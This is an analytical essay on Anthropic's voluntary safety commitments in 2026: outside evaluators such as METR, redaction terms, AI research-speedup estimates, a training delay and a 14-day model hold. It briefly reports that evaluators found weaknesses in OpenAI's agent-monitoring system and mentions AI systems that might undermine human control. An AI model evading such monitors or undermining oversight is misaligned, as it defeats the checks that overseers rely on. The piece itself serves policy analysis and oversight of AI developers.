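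The condition in version 3.0 leaves Anthropic even more room, because the company itself judges whether its lead is significant. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as currently winning the race, but a developer can always call its lead too narrow to risk. A conditional pledge would be stronger if the condition were a public fact. For instance, Anthropic could promise to pause for two months whenever two named rivals did.

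Anthropic also decides whether it has reached the policy's remaining thresholds, one of which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was a speedup just below twofold. It thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but considered an overall speedup of more than twofold plausible. METR, which read both versions, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

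METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a post quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluding that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". An honest company could place a figure of 1.97 on either side of that threshold. The public learned how close the call was only because an outsider had read the private report.

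### Who the embedded evaluators are

On September 12, 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how Anthropic trains its models as well as the finished products. Altman supported the idea, and OpenAI promised within days to match it.

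Both companies also promised independence. Amodei wanted evaluators to be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that on October 5 both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic's position had reportedly softened by October 8.

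Anthropic announced its terms a week later. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information is too sensitive to publish, so evaluators should see it and share their reasoned conclusions. It also sets out requirements for evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate. The terms differ a great deal between evaluators.

| Evaluator | Who pays | What it may see | What it may publish |
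|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, though Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see | Its findings, with redactions that it can publicly dispute |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Not stated | Material for reviewing one chapter of the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Anthropic | Less than METR, on terms still at an early stage | Less than METR |

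Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware and office space, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architectures. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. These are better terms than METR had for its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI could block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

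METR's work at OpenAI since September looks more like a project than an ongoing presence. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents, and METR reported in October that they had found several new weaknesses. Anthropic had let a METR employee do similar work in March, six months before either company made its pledge.

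None of these evaluators can stop a training run or a release. METR can warn the company and publish, but Anthropic can end the arrangement. Amodei cited bank examiners as the model, but they are backed by a regulator, and the bank can't dismiss them.

### What the public got from deep access

On November 5, METR published its most detailed look inside a developer, Anthropic. The work began on August 12, before Amodei's pledge, and Anthropic treats it as separate from the embedded evaluators, but it is the best available guide to what those evaluators might achieve. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

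METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR's main benchmark measure gave 1.9 times, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

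METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check it. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It complained that the public "must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal".

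Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster" and so increase the risk that METR was worried about. This is a good reason to keep the methods out of a public report, but Anthropic could still show the full version to a second evaluator or to the federal testing centre, either of which could then tell the public whether METR's conclusions followed from the evidence.

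Companies also have some reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### The delay and the 14-day hold

When Amodei set out his principles for legislation on November 30, he also described steps Anthropic was already taking voluntarily. It had moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if its safety work was not ready by then. It would also hold each new frontier model for 14 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports him saying that no incident prompted the delay, and that the company used the time to move staff to security work and fix more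 than 18,000 security issues.

Amodei proposed that the law require a hold of 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own 14-day hold is about a sixth to a quarter as long. It has little direct effect on the pace of research. If a new model would make research 20% faster than the old one, waiting 14 days to use it loses 2.8 days' worth of progress, while waiting 90 days loses 18.

Amodei argues that the short hold stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. That would help if somebody used the two weeks to examine the model, but METR needed eleven weeks for its November assessment, which is within the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants for everyone. A team already inside the company could probably work faster, though it would still have to choose what to skip.

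Anthropic has a fair reason for the difference, since it would lose part of its lead by observing a long hold that rivals don't. The company says it may lengthen the hold over time, but it is also free to shorten it.

### Which of these steps were costly signals

A step is informative if a careless company would find it more expensive than a careful one would.

| Step | How much more would it cost a careless company? | Can Anthropic reverse it alone? |
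|---|---|---|
| Letting METR publish without a veto | Much more, because METR would find more to report | Yes, for future work |
| Delaying training by six weeks | Little more, since the lost time is the same | It can't recover time already lost, but can end the delay |
| Holding new models for 14 days | Little more | Yes |
| Hiring an evaluator that needs approval to publish | Little more, since the company can suppress bad findings | Yes |

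METR's right to publish is the strongest signal, and METR has already used it. Two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR publicly said that the company's August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration under way. Many companies would have postponed such a review until after the sale. The finding was embarrassing, but investors may like to hear that a company's models are improving twice as fast as before.

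The training delay is harder to judge. It probably cost Anthropic significant money, but outsiders first learned of the November date when Amodei announced that the company would miss it, so they couldn't tell how firm the plan had been. Anthropic could also keep using its computers while it waited. Any developer would want to find 18,000 security faults, so the delay's benefits offset part of its cost.

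Amodei announced the delay eleven days after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Announcing it before the sale would have been riskier, and Karpf had complained in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". METR's staff could make the delay more informative by confirming when training starts and what the company did in the meantime.

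### Ties between evaluators and the company

Karpf asks who will pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company employees beside them will eventually apply for jobs there. If the company matches those salaries, the evaluators depend on it from the start. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraudulent accounts it audited.

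METR takes no fee and had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so the worry about pay applies more to Faculty. The worry about future jobs applies to METR too, and METR can do this work only if developers keep inviting it in. METR and Redwood admitted that the risk of deterring developers from using outside evaluators had shaped their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report on the Hugging Face break-in. A law giving evaluators a right of entry would remove that pressure, which rules about fees would not do.

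METR is also checking a kind of policy it helped to promote. In September 2023 it published an explanation of responsible scaling policies and why it found them promising. Its recent reviews don't suggest that this has made it lenient, but a legislator choosing evaluators might want at least one that never advocated the approach.

The team is also small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and he expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, though he would still rather have them there than not.

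### Approval without control

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield aimed their warning about a "stamp of approval" at Amodei's legislative proposals, but it applies more strongly to the voluntary version. His proposed law would at least let an agency block a model, whereas an embedded evaluator can only object. If the evaluator doesn't object, the company can mention its presence in every safety announcement.

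METR's November reports contradicted the company on an important point, so they did more than endorse its claims. But METR also agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, although it has no settled method for showing this. Cotra (2026), *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the science of loss-of-control risk as being at an early stage. Nobody can reliably measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could prove false. Cotra therefore thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". For now, evaluators are more useful for getting evidence out of a company than for certifying that it is safe.

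### Whether slowing down suits the leader

Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but says that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. The February rewrite of the scaling policy supports the claim about revision. The claim about benefit is strongest for agreements that slow everyone equally, because these would keep Anthropic near the front. It doesn't hold for a delay that Anthropic imposes only on itself, which gives rivals six weeks to catch up.

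A leader might even lose more than its rivals from a general slowdown. If AI is doing much of the work of improving AI, as METR thinks, the company with the best model gains the most from using it immediately, so a 90-day hold would hurt it more than a rival with a weaker model. Nobody outside the companies can yet say which effect is larger.

Amodei replies that voluntary steps raise standards at other companies, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also accepts that this works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

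His evidence about recruits comes from his memory, but other facts support him. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published scaling policies after Anthropic did, and OpenAI took only days to promise embedded evaluators. The same influence can lower standards. Competitors had less reason to make a pause pledge once the company best known for one had given it up.

Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary actions "first steps" towards following his proposed framework, which he hopes to formalise over time, and he says that he will make passing such a law one of his top priorities. Legislators can help by treating the voluntary terms as a minimum. Anthropic already lets METR publish without a veto, so it would have trouble justifying a federal law that gives evaluators less.
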